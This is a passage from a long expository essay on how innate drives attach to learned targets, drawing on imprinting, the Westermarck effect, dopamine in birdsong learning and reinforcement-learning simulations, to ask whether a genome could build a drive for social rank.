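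The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that an innate drive can attach to a general property as well as to a particular object. It is weaker evidence that the drive can attach to an abstract concept, because sameness of shape or colour is visible at a glance and one person's rank over another usually is not. The ducklings also learned sameness because it happened to be a feature of the first moving things they saw, not because the genome specified it as a target.

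### Boxes, boots and people

Ducklings do not seem to inherit a full concept of a mother, since they will follow a foam cube on a fishing line. Chicks become attached to plastic cylinders and computer screens, and both ducklings and chicks will imprint on people. Goslings followed Lorenz and, by popular account, his boots.

A coarse innate proxy would produce these mistakes, since the objects are conspicuous, most of them move, and the bird meets them at the age when it would normally meet its mother.

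Learning still works normally when the proxy picks out the wrong object. A chick that imprints on a red box learns to recognise the box, prefers it to a blue cylinder and stays close to it. The box provides nothing, so these errors are hard to explain if attachment depends on what the mother provides.

Some wrong objects work better than others. Movement and sound attract chicks especially strongly, and red or blue objects are more effective than green or yellow ones. A stuffed hen also benefits from having a head. The proxy therefore seems to be a set of rough preferences that add up, rather than a single pass-or-fail test. A hen satisfies most of these preferences at once, so a chick would usually choose her over a box if both were present.

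### Why rank has no such cue

Imprinting shows that a genome can attach a drive to a learned representation when a sensory cue marks the right example early in life. A chick's representation of its own mother is learned, since the chick can tell her apart from similar hens, and its drive to follow her comes to depend on that representation. A drive can therefore attach to a learned representation even when its location in the brain is unpredictable.

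Rank is harder to mark than a hen. A hen is a single object that stays in view for hours, so the cue and the thing to be learned are in the same place at the same time. When a crowd falls silent for a village elder, a child notices the elder, the crowd, the silence and perhaps a ceremonial chair. A detector for attentive faces could signal that something important was happening, but not which of these things mattered. The child would have to see many such scenes, with different people and chairs, to learn that the elder's standing is what they have in common.

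The cues for rank often have other causes. People smile at someone they admire, but also at babies, jokes and customers. They look at a leader who is speaking, but also at someone who has just dropped a tray.

Timing is another problem. A chick can form a usable representation of its mother within hours, while the sensitive period is still open, but a child takes years to learn what counts as high rank in its society and may have to learn again after changing schools or moving abroad. A connection fixed in the first days of life would attach the drive to a face or a voice, long before the child had any concept of rank. An innate drive for rank would need cues that kept working throughout childhood and a connection that could change as the concept developed.

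## Sexual imprinting, kin avoidance and birdsong: drives whose target is learned early

Some drives become active long after an animal has learned their target. A male zebra finch learns in the nest what a mate should look like, weeks before he starts courting, and some sparrows memorise a song in spring but don't sing it until autumn. A human drive for rank would probably also have to use things that a child learned years earlier, so these cases are a closer comparison than filial imprinting, in which a duckling follows its mother from the day it learns what she looks like.

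### Animals raised by another species

Sexual imprinting is early learning about what a mate should look, sound or smell like, usually with a parent as the model. Researchers have reported it in more than 100 species of birds, as well as in fish, insects, spiders and mammals (Gómez‐Llano, Navarro‐López and Gilman, 2016, *The coevolution of sexual imprinting by males and females*).

The main evidence comes from cross-fostering, in which experimenters give eggs or newborn animals to parents of another species. In the 1960s and 1970s the ethologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches. As adults, these males courted Bengalese females and largely ignored females of their own species. When Immelmann left them with only zebra finch females, many paired and raised young, but they went back to courting Bengalese finches when given a choice again, in some cases years later.

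Keith Kendrick and colleagues had sheep mothers raise newborn goats and goat mothers raise newborn sheep (described in Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus, 2022, *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference*). The young animals also had contact with their own species growing up. As adults, both sexes still preferred to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species, while control animals chose only their own. The effect was stronger in males. Males kept their preference even after three years with only their own species, while females changed theirs within a year or two.

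A lamb gets milk and grooming from its foster mother, so conditioning could explain part of this result. Quintana and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers separated rat pups from their mother, then gently stroked them on lemon-scented bedding. In their first sexual encounter as adults, the males ejaculated preferentially with a lemon-scented female. Pups stroked without the scent did not develop this preference. The comfort of being stroked had therefore helped set the target of the sex drive before that drive was active.

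The sexual drive can get its target through early learning, but later experience can also change that target. Adult male rats that had mated with females wearing a small jacket came to prefer females wearing one, and a drug that blocks opioid receptors prevented this.

### A mallard that flocked with mallards and courted geese

Konrad Lorenz described a male mallard that grew up with greylag geese as foster parents and other mallards as siblings. As an adult it flocked with mallards but courted geese. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, concludes that the bird had learned from its siblings which birds to flock with and from its foster mother which birds to court.

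The mallard's flocking and courtship drives took their targets from different companions. If both drives had used a single learned concept of "my kind", the bird would have flocked with and courted the same species. Each drive must therefore have its own connection to what the bird has learned, and something inherited must influence which companion sets each drive's target.

That inherited part differs between species. Lorenz also described a male Muscovy duck that grew up with a human foster parent and mallard siblings. It later courted mallards, so Muscovy ducks seem to learn whom to court from their siblings. These observations cover very few birds and don't show how the brain selects the companion. For example, the mallard might have learned its flocking and courtship targets at different ages, with a different companion mattering more at each age. But that would still require separate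 connections for flocking and courtship.

A brother and sister raised by the same parents can learn different targets for courtship. Gómez‐Llano and colleagues note that male zebra finches learn their mother's beak colour and females learn their father's.

The bird imprints on a type of animal rather than one individual. A jackdaw that grew up with a human keeper courted humans when it matured, but not the keeper. Cofnas points out that imprinting normally works this way, since a parent is a good example of the right species but a poor choice of mate.

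Some birds prefer partners that differ slightly from the animals they grew up with. McCabe reports that Japanese quail of both sexes preferred their first cousins to the birds they were reared with. Chickens have a similar preference for slight novelty, but it doesn't develop if researchers destroy the IMM, the brain region that stores the memory of the imprinted object, shortly after hatching. The same early memory may therefore guide both filial and sexual behaviour, with chicks approaching what matches it and adults preferring what differs slightly from it.

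### How detailed the stored target is

Sexual imprinting may determine which species a bird courts but have little effect on which individual it prefers. Schielzeth, Bolund and Forstmeier (2010), in *Heritability of and early environment effects on variation in mating preferences*, tested this in zebra finches, all raised by foster parents of their own species. They compared 44 pairs of genetic sisters raised apart with 44 pairs of unrelated females raised by the same foster parents. Each female had eight one-hour tests in which she could spend time near either of two males.

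If the females had imprinted on their foster father's particular features, foster sisters should have preferred similar males. The correlation between their choices was only 0.12, and it fell to 0.05 when the researchers allowed for the slight agreement among all females about which males were attractive. Both correlations were the same for genetic sisters, and none of the four was statistically significant.

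Schielzeth and colleagues still consider the evidence for imprinting on foster parents of another species very good. The females in their study had lived with other young birds from day 35 to about day 100, which may have weakened the foster father's influence. But the result suggests that researchers should expect small effects in people, who nearly all grow up with human parents.

### Whether people choose partners who resemble a parent

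Several studies have found that people's partners resemble their opposite-sex parent. Bressan (2020) reviews them in *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences for eye colour*. One example uses Hawaiian marriage records for 980 people who had married twice. Of those whose parents came from different ethnic groups, about 60% married into the group of their opposite-sex parent, and they tended to do so again when they remarried.

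Imprinting is only one explanation for why people's partners resemble their parents. If a woman with a black father and a white mother marries a black man, she may have inherited her mother's taste in men. People also tend to marry within their own ethnic group, whose members often have similar eye colours, so a wife's eyes may match those of her husband's mother even if he never noticed the colour of either. An internet survey of 394 men and 303 women found that their partners and opposite-sex parents had similar eye colours, but it did not record ethnic background.

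Studies of faces have given inconsistent results. Two found that people's partners looked like their opposite-sex parent, but later studies did not replicate this. In an Indonesian village, 24 men liked a face altered to resemble their own mother less than other men did. Another study, of 96 people, found no overall preference for faces altered to resemble either parent.

Bressan tried to avoid these problems by testing preferences directly. In an online study, 1,440 men, nearly all Italian, saw pairs of photographs of the same woman, one with light eyes and one with dark eyes, and chose the one they would prefer as a partner. Men whose mothers had light eyes chose light-eyed women more often, while their fathers' eye colour made no difference. In an earlier study of more than 1,000 women, only the father's eye colour had an effect.

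If familiarity alone explained the result, both parents' eye colour should have mattered. Inherited taste is harder to rule out, because a father who likes light eyes may marry a light-eyed woman and pass that preference on to their son. Bressan's best evidence against this is that the mother's eye colour had no effect among the third of men who had felt most rejected by her in childhood, whereas a taste inherited from the father should not depend on how the mother treated her son.

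The effect in men was weak, however. If mothers' eye colour made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about once in 25 studies. The men also had to recall how their mothers had treated them, in some cases decades earlier. Bressan describes the earlier evidence as inconclusive, and these two studies leave human sexual imprinting plausible but far less certain than imprinting in finches or sheep.

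### The Westermarck effect

In 1891 the Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together from early childhood seldom desire each other as adults. If he was right, people learn early whom to avoid as sexual partners. The anthropologist James Frazer objected that there would be no need to forbid incest if people already disliked it. But laws forbid many acts that most people have no wish to commit, so the taboo doesn't settle whether Westermarck was right.

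Siblings are a poor test of whether growing up together reduces sexual attraction, because they also face social disapproval of incest. Researchers therefore looked for unrelated people who grew up together and were free to marry. On many Israeli kibbutzim, small groups of children of similar age slept, ate and played together in a children's house. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found only about 14 between members of the same group. None of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

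These figures mean little without an estimate of how many such marriages to expect. Each group contained only a few possible partners, women often marry slightly older men, and military service introduced kibbutz members to many other people. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in these groups. Many remembered being attracted to group members, and few reported any aversion. Shor and Simchai suggest that the closeness of the group discouraged relationships.

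In Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl and raised her to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor marriages" with ordinary ones, in which the couple met as adults. Nearly half of 132 minor marriages involved divorce, separation or adultery by the wife, compared with about a tenth of 171 ordinary marriages. Couples in minor marriages also had about 30% fewer children.

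This is better evidence than the kibbutz data because the marriages took place whether or not the couple wanted them. But minor marriages were also cheaper and less prestigious, and families often treated adopted girls badly. Wolf replied that the age of adoption mattered. Marriages did worst when the girl arrived in her first few years, whereas poverty and low prestige should have harmed the marriages of girls who arrived later just as much.

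### Two cues for recognising a sibling

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) asked what cues the brain might use to identify a sibling. They proposed two:

- Seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which is usually available only to an older sibling.
- Living with another child for many years, which is available to both.

They surveyed about 600 people, asking among other things how many favours they did for a sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling and how disgusting they found the thought of sex with them. Among people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother, generosity and disgust both increased with the number of years they had lived together. People who had seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother reported high levels of both, and the number of years made little difference.

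A general taboo cannot easily explain this pattern, because it applies equally to older and younger siblings, however long they lived together. The cues also predicted people's feelings about adopted and step-siblings, whom they knew to be unrelated. Cofnas likewise argues that merely knowing someone is a relative has little effect on attraction. He cites reports of strong attraction between relatives who were separated at birth and met as adults, but many come from people who sought help, so they don't show how common such attraction is.

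The study measured what people said about imagined situations. It also could not assign children to households, so the length of time together may partly reflect how stable or affectionate a family was. The different pattern in older and younger siblings makes that explanation less likely, though a large age gap also changes a relationship in other ways.

The proposed mechanism is useful for the grounding problem because one cue depends on something the child has already learned. A child must first learn to recognise its mother, and seeing her nurse a baby can then mark that baby as a sibling. In this way, a drive could be aimed at a fairly abstract relation such as kinship, with each learned target helping to identify the next. Tooby and Cosmides favour innate concepts, but these results would also fit two innate proxies that become connected to the learned representation of a particular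 child.

The mallard learned a different target for each of two drives, whereas here one target affects two drives, making the same brother someone to help and someone to avoid as a sexual partner.

### Storing a song

Many songbirds learn their song from an adult tutor, usually their father. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2024) describes classic experiments on white-crowned sparrows, which hear adult song in spring but don't begin to sing until autumn. Young birds that heard a tutor in spring and then lived in isolation still developed a normal song. Birds that never heard a tutor did not develop one, and neither did birds that became deaf between hearing the song and practising it. So to develop a normal song, a sparrow needs to remember the tutor's song and hear its own attempts.

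Only male zebra finches sing, and the stages of memorising and practising a song overlap. A male usually memorises his tutor's song by about 35 days of age, practises it thousands of times, and settles on a fixed song at about 90 days.

Part of the template is innate. The genome seems to provide a rough rhythm for the sounds that the bird learns from experience. Makoto Araki and colleagues let Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches, which learned the Bengalese syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. The researchers also found neurons that responded to these gaps.

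### Dopamine signals in singing birds

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that acts as a reward signal in many kinds of learning. When an animal works for food or juice, its dopamine neurons typically become more active if the reward is better than expected and less active if it is worse. In 2016, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether these neurons also respond to the quality of a bird's song, even though the bird gets no food for singing well (*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*).

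Researchers recorded from 26 adult zebra finches and played a brief sound over one syllable in a little under half of the birds' songs, so that the birds seemed to hear themselves make a mistake. Of 125 neurons in the dopamine area of the midbrain, 17 responded to the errors, including 13 of the 14 that the researchers could trace to Area X, a part of the striatum devoted to singing. The firing rate of the 17 neurons fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the syllable was undistorted.

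Firing rose more when the bird had less reason to expect an undistorted syllable. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Undistorted versions of the first syllable increased firing by 67%, compared with 22% for the second.

The neurons did not respond when the researchers played recordings of the song, distorted or undistorted, to a silent bird. The distorted sound therefore counted as bad only when the bird was trying to sing something else, and was not simply unpleasant in itself.

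These birds were adults maintaining a song they already knew. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X in six young males as they learned. They scored each attempt at a syllable by how close it came to the bird's own eventual adult version, compared with the previous 11 attempts:

score = average distance of the last 11 attempts − distance of this attempt

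If the last 11 attempts at a syllable were on average 10 units from the adult version, an attempt 8 units away scores +2. A few weeks later, when the average has fallen to 6, an attempt 8 units away scores −2. Dopamine tracked this score, rising after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables in the study and falling after the worst tenth for all 25.

Over the next several hundred attempts on the same day, the syllable tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine. Reinforcement learning would produce this pattern, but Kasdin and colleagues note that they did not manipulate dopamine and so could not show that it caused the change.

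*Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of young zebra finches, also found that dopamine in Area X tracked the quality of each attempt. According to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025), the birds practised alone in soundproof rooms, and their dopamine rose whenever they sang but rose more when they sang well for their age. When drugs in Area X blocked dopamine or acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, the birds kept singing but made much less progress.

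Dopamine remains important after a bird has learned its song. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that the dopamine peak moved from the end of the song towards the beginning as young birds matured. In reward experiments, the dopamine response similarly moves from the reward to whatever predicts it. When they suppressed dopamine for a tenth of a second near the beginning or end of each song, the songs of 7 of 10 adults deteriorated over the following days. The same suppression in the middle of the song affected only 1 of 7 birds.

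Birdsong is the clearest documented case of a reward signal that depends on a learned standard. A bird's standard depends on which tutor it heard, so the genome cannot contain it. The sounds have no fixed value, and a bird practising alone gets no outside reward. Researchers have also recorded the signal directly, whereas the studies of imprinting and siblings mostly infer a connection from behaviour.

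The exact standard is less certain. Kasdin and colleagues used the bird's own adult song as the standard, which resembles the tutor's song but is never identical to it. Yazaki-Sugiyama points out that brothers copy different parts of their father's song, and that learning ends at a certain age however good the copy is. The bird may therefore compare its singing with a plan for its own song, which would still be learned because the bird formed it after hearing the tutor. Kasdin and colleagues also found that when a bird was adding a sound from its tutor's song, attempts containing that sound came with more dopamine.

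### How a learned song could produce an error signal

The comparison seems to raise the grounding problem again, because different cells may store the song in each bird. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose a circuit that would not need to find them. In their computer model, it works as follows:

1. While the young bird listens to its tutor, an auditory area receives the song together with timing signals from the area that will later control singing.
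2. Connections in the auditory area adjust until they cancel the tutor's song, so that hearing it causes little activity.
3. When the bird sings, the parts that match the memory cancel out, and the parts that don't match leave some activity behind.
4. The remaining activity is an error signal, which can reach the dopamine neurons through connections that the genome specifies.

The genome would only have to connect the output of the whole area to the dopamine neurons, without specifying which cell represents which note. Gong and colleagues used the model's error signal to train a simple simulated learner, which learned to reproduce the sound patterns of real adult songs. The version of the model in which learning changed the connections to and from inhibitory neurons best matched recordings from adult finches. Nobody has yet shown that young birds acquire their error signal this way.

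According to Asterisk, the same dopamine circuits suppress their error signals when a male sings to a potential mate rather than practising alone. An inherited system can therefore control when the learned standard matters, even if it contains no information about the song itself.

A similar circuit for rank would be harder to build. Songbirds have brain areas devoted to song, so the genome can connect a whole area to the reward system. Thoughts about rank probably share the cortex with thoughts about everything else, so a mismatch there could mean many things besides a loss of respect. A child would also need some example of being respected, equivalent to the complete song that a young finch hears and learns to copy.

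## Simulations in which simple innate signals teach a learner

Researchers can decide exactly what is innate in a simulated learner and then observe what it learns. If it acquires a drive or a concept from a crude signal, that signal is enough, at least in the simulated world. Only experiments on animals and people can show whether brains use the same mechanism.

### How reward spreads to a token

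Temporal-difference learning is a standard method by which a program learns what is worth having. The learner estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, or state, and corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- V(s) is the estimated future reward from state s.
- r is the reward that arrives as the learner leaves state s.
- s′ is the state that comes next, and V(s′) is its estimated value.
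- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.
- α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience can shift the estimate.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. The dopamine signals in singing finches resemble this error.

Suppose an animal presses a lever, gets a token and exchanges the token for food. The food gives a reward of 1, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all values start at 0. On the first trial, the food raises the token's value to 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. The lever's value stays at 0, because the token's value was still 0 when the animal received it. On the second trial, the lever's value rises to 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225. The table continues the calculation, with no food after the fourth trial.

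| Trial | Food? | Value of the lever | Value of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | No | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 6 | No | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 7 | No | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 8 | No | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The lever's value rises once more on trial 5, because the animal receives the token before it finds out that the token no longer buys anything. After that, both values fall towards zero.

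The token is a conditioned reinforcer as long as its value is above zero. On trial 2, pressing the lever produces a prediction error of 0.45 before any food arrives, and this error makes the animal more likely to press the lever again, much as food would.

This mechanism avoids the grounding problem for things like tokens. The rule updates the value of whatever state the learner is in, so the genome need not specify which cells will represent a token. It only has to supply the reward r, for example from a sweet taste.

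However, a value that comes from this mechanism alone lasts only while the token keeps leading to reward. Money would gradually lose its appeal if it stopped buying anything. Hoarded money would lose its appeal too, because if the animal just holds the token and nothing happens, the next state is the same as the current one, and the rule gives V + 0.5[0.9V − V] = 0.95V, a loss of 5% at every step.

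Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe how psychologists used this kind of fading to decide whether curiosity is learned. Most concluded that it is innate, contrary to an influential theory that all motives other than bodily needs get their force from being paired with those needs. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating. The chance to explore stays rewarding without further pairing with food, and children start exploring too soon after birth to have learned that it brings benefits. A drive for rank would pass the same test if it appeared early in life and persisted for years without bringing any other benefit.

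Brains don't rely on the temporal-difference rule alone. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to stay away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although it had never brought them anything pleasant. Under the temporal-difference rule, the lever's value should have stayed negative until the rats had tasted the salt again and liked it. An innate need can therefore change how attractive a learned cue is without new trials.

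### Letting selection choose the reward

The reward r is an input to the temporal-difference rule. In an animal, evolved circuits supply it, so some researchers have used a form of selection to choose the reward in their simulations.

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) gave each simulated creature two neural networks. The first was inherited, stayed fixed for life and rated how good the creature's current situation was. The second chose actions and learned from whether the rating rose or fell. Creatures whose ratings better matched what helped them survive and reproduce learned more useful behaviour and left more offspring, so selection shaped what the creatures found rewarding. Populations that could both learn and evolve did better than those that could do only one.

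The inherited ratings in this model serve as the value function V in temporal-difference learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched instead for the best reward function r, a rule that assigns a reward to each state, and left each simulated agent to learn its own values. They tried thousands of reward functions, without simulating generations of animals, and measured the fitness of each by how much food agents ate over a lifetime.

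In their boxes experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it then. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. The boxes stayed in the same place throughout an agent's life, but their location differed between agents.

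The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a high reward for having just eaten, but also rewarded opening boxes. In the fuller report by Singh and colleagues, a hungry agent received a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, and between −0.01 and −0.05 in every other state where it was hungry. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

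An agent rewarded only for eating could still learn to value opening boxes, as an animal learns to value a token. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000. Conditioning could not make boxes attractive during this period, because opening one had never led to food. The best reward function still gave opening a box a higher reward (−0.01) than the alternatives (−0.05). Its agents spent the first half of their lives playing with the boxes and learning the way to them, and they began eating at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

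A reward for a means to an end can also be too strong. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, only eating counted for fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that did better than rewarding eating alone made thirst unpleasant, and the best penalty for thirst was only 0.04. Some other reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that agents drank too much and ate too little.

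### When a means is worth rewarding

In these experiments, selection favours an innate reward for a means to an end when the means is useful in nearly every environment and agents would learn its usefulness too slowly on their own. Opening boxes helped agents wherever the boxes were, so it was useful to build a reward for it into the reward function. Each agent still had to learn how to reach the boxes, because the route differed between agents.

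Such a reward is less useful to an agent that lives longer. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually find the best behaviour if it had unlimited time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method, but their agents usually died before then.

Better learning also weakens the case, as their foraging experiment illustrates. An agent looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and could see it only when standing on the same square. After the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its route using a model of the world that it learned from experience, but the model could not represent that the worm had moved. An agent rewarded only for eating therefore got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60.

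The best reward function the researchers found was:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term is close to 1 if the agent has not taken that action there for a long time and 0 if it did so on the previous step. Agents with this reward kept searching all the corridors and ate about 409 worms. Their model of the world was still mistaken, but the reward for novelty kept them from getting stuck because of it. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally that well-designed internal rewards can compensate for an agent's limitations.

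Rewards for the means to reproduction would be a disadvantage to an agent that fully understood the world. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that such an agent would leave more descendants if it cared only about leaving descendants.

A person has only a handful of children, often decades after the behaviour that made them possible, so reproduction gives far too little feedback to learn from, even though people live long and learn well. Rank, as a means to reproduction, is therefore a plausible candidate for an innate reward, provided that it helped people to have and raise children in most past societies. Money is too recent to be a candidate.

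Selection also needs to be strong enough to maintain a reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated populations whose members were born, reproduced and died. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food.

These simulations help explain why evolution might favour an innate reward for rank, but not how a genome could build one. In the boxes experiment, the researchers gave every agent an input that meant "half-open", so the reward function could refer to it directly, but a brain has no such labelled input for rank.

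### Learning to recognise hands and gaze

In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a program that learns the concept of a human hand with the help of a crude innate signal. Hands are hard to learn because they are small, change shape constantly and seldom stand out in a scene, yet babies learn to recognise them within months.

The innate signal was a detector for what Ullman and colleagues call mover events, in which something that is moving makes something still move or change after touching it. The program learned from about 65 minutes of black-and-white video of people walking about, gesturing and handling objects. No one told it what a hand was. It worked as follows:

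1. The program divided each frame into small squares. It looked for a square that had been still for two seconds, that something moved into and out of within a second, and that then stayed still but looked different. This happens, for example, when someone picks up a cup.
2. It cut out the area around each mover event and followed the moving object for up to two seconds. This produced 2,500 training images, of which about 65% showed hands.
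3. It trained a standard image classifier to tell these images from 2,500 others taken from nearby parts of the scene.
4. It used the classifier's most confident detections as new training examples. One part of the program learned what hands look like, another learned where they are in relation to the face and arms, and each part supplied examples for the other.

After the third step, 97% of the things the program identified as hands were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly ones grasping something. After three rounds of the fourth step, it did nearly as well as a version that learned from images people had labelled.

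Ullman and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the training images:

| How the program chose its training images | Share that showed hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Strong motion of any kind | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Areas that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Areas likely to contain any object | 0.2% |

The last two methods found too few hands to train a detector. Strong motion worked better but still produced a poor detector. When the researchers set two detectors to find 2% of the hands in the test videos, 91% of the detections were correct for the one trained with mover events and 27% for the one trained with motion in general. Videos that adults filmed of their own moving hands did not work well either, perhaps because a hand looks different from its owner's viewpoint.

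The learner became more accurate than its teacher. About a third of the original training images were wrong, but the mistakes had little in common, while the hands resembled each other. An innate proxy for approval or rank could also teach the right concept despite many mistakes, as long as the mistakes were varied. If they all came from one source, such as salesmen's smiles, the learner might learn the wrong concept.

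The program then used the same signal to learn to judge where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the program stored an image of the person's face at the start of each mover event and assumed that the person was looking towards the event. To estimate where a new face was looking, it averaged the directions for the ten most similar stored faces, giving more weight to the closest matches.

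The researchers used videos of eight people moving objects around a table, each making about 50 moves. They trained the program on seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each person. Its accuracy was close to that of two adults who judged the same images. They left out test images in which the program could not find the face or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees, so the test was somewhat easier than real life.

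Asterisk describes this as a chain in which the program first learns to recognise hands and then uses them to learn about gaze. In the model, mover events taught both skills directly. Asterisk also suggests that the chain might continue, with a child following a caretaker's gaze to attend to the same things, which helps the child imitate and work out what other people are thinking. Ullman and colleagues did not simulate these further steps.

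The program also needed a working face detector, the ability to follow moving objects, and a built-in assumption that hands and faces are linked. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether babies are born with mover detection or learn it very early from something simpler. They suggest a test that resembles the imprinting experiments. If babies often watch a machine move objects, they should come to expect the machine to behave like a hand.

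The model suggests one way around the difficulty of finding a learned concept in the brain. The genome could specify which circuit receives the teaching signal from the mover detector, even though it can't specify which features that circuit will use to recognise hands. The circuit's output would then come to mean "hand" in every normal brain, and other innate circuits could connect to it without searching the cortex for the concept.

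### Raising chicks and machines in the same world

Computer models and animals are hard to compare because they usually learn from very different experiences. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University avoid this problem by raising newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object is an image on a screen. They then build a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and let a computer model learn there.

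*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study imprinting. The chicks spent a week with one object that rocked back and forth, so they saw it only from a limited range of angles. The researchers then raised 312 simulated agents in the virtual chamber. The agents could move and turn, and were rewarded only for novelty, as measured by one of three curiosity algorithms.

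When one screen showed the familiar object and the other was blank, the chicks spent 88% of their time near the object and the agents spent 59%. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. The agents' results also varied by algorithm, with one type spending 67% of its time near the object and another spending 50%, no better than chance.

The gap was larger when the chicks and agents had to choose between the familiar object, usually seen from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one. In this test, 87% of the chicks recognised their object across the new views, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like the view they had seen in training.

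Pak and colleagues conclude that curiosity and trial and error are enough for a rudimentary form of imprinting. The agents probably did not become attached to the object as chicks do. In a chamber with only one moving thing, an agent that seeks novelty has a reason to stay near it even without a social drive. Chicks have more specific predispositions and learn much more consistently. The lack of a social drive could explain why so few agents imprinted, but so could their very simple visual system, and the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

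A better visual system closes much of the gap in recognition. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on 10,000 views from each version of the virtual chamber. Networks trained with five different learning methods told the two objects apart from new angles with 69% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Those that learned from the order of the views also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

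Part of this ability was present before any training. An untrained network with 34 layers scored 76%. A 10-layer network scored 60% untrained and 89% with the best learning method. Even before training, these networks have a built-in structure modelled on animal vision, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image.

The networks could recognise the object but had no drive to approach it. To measure recognition, the researchers trained a separate classifier on images labelled by object. The chicks had no labels, and used what they had learned to decide which screen to approach. The study is therefore good evidence that a learner can form the concept of a particular object from very limited experience, but it did not test how a drive becomes connected to that concept.

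Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves with settings for chicks. They trained networks without this built-in structure on up to 160,000 images of the waves, and the networks learned to treat images that came close together in time as similar. The networks developed three features found in newborn animals' visual systems: early layers became sensitive to edges, later layers became sensitive to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger parts of the image.

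Pandey and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the structure of a newborn's visual system could come from learning before birth, without genetic instructions. But genes build the retina that produces the waves, so the genome may supply the training material instead of the finished wiring. Lehrman would probably have liked the result, because it shows concretely how a seemingly innate ability could develop from experience. But it does not explain the preference for faces, because detecting shapes does not by itself make a newborn approach one shape rather than another.

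Some of what chicks know also seems to resist experience. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues tested whether chicks expect an object to continue existing after it goes out of sight. Chicks passed the tests even if they had grown up in a virtual world where no object moved behind another. Chicks that had seen thousands of events violating this expectation still behaved as if hidden objects continue to exist. A learner that only adapted to its surroundings should have changed its expectations.

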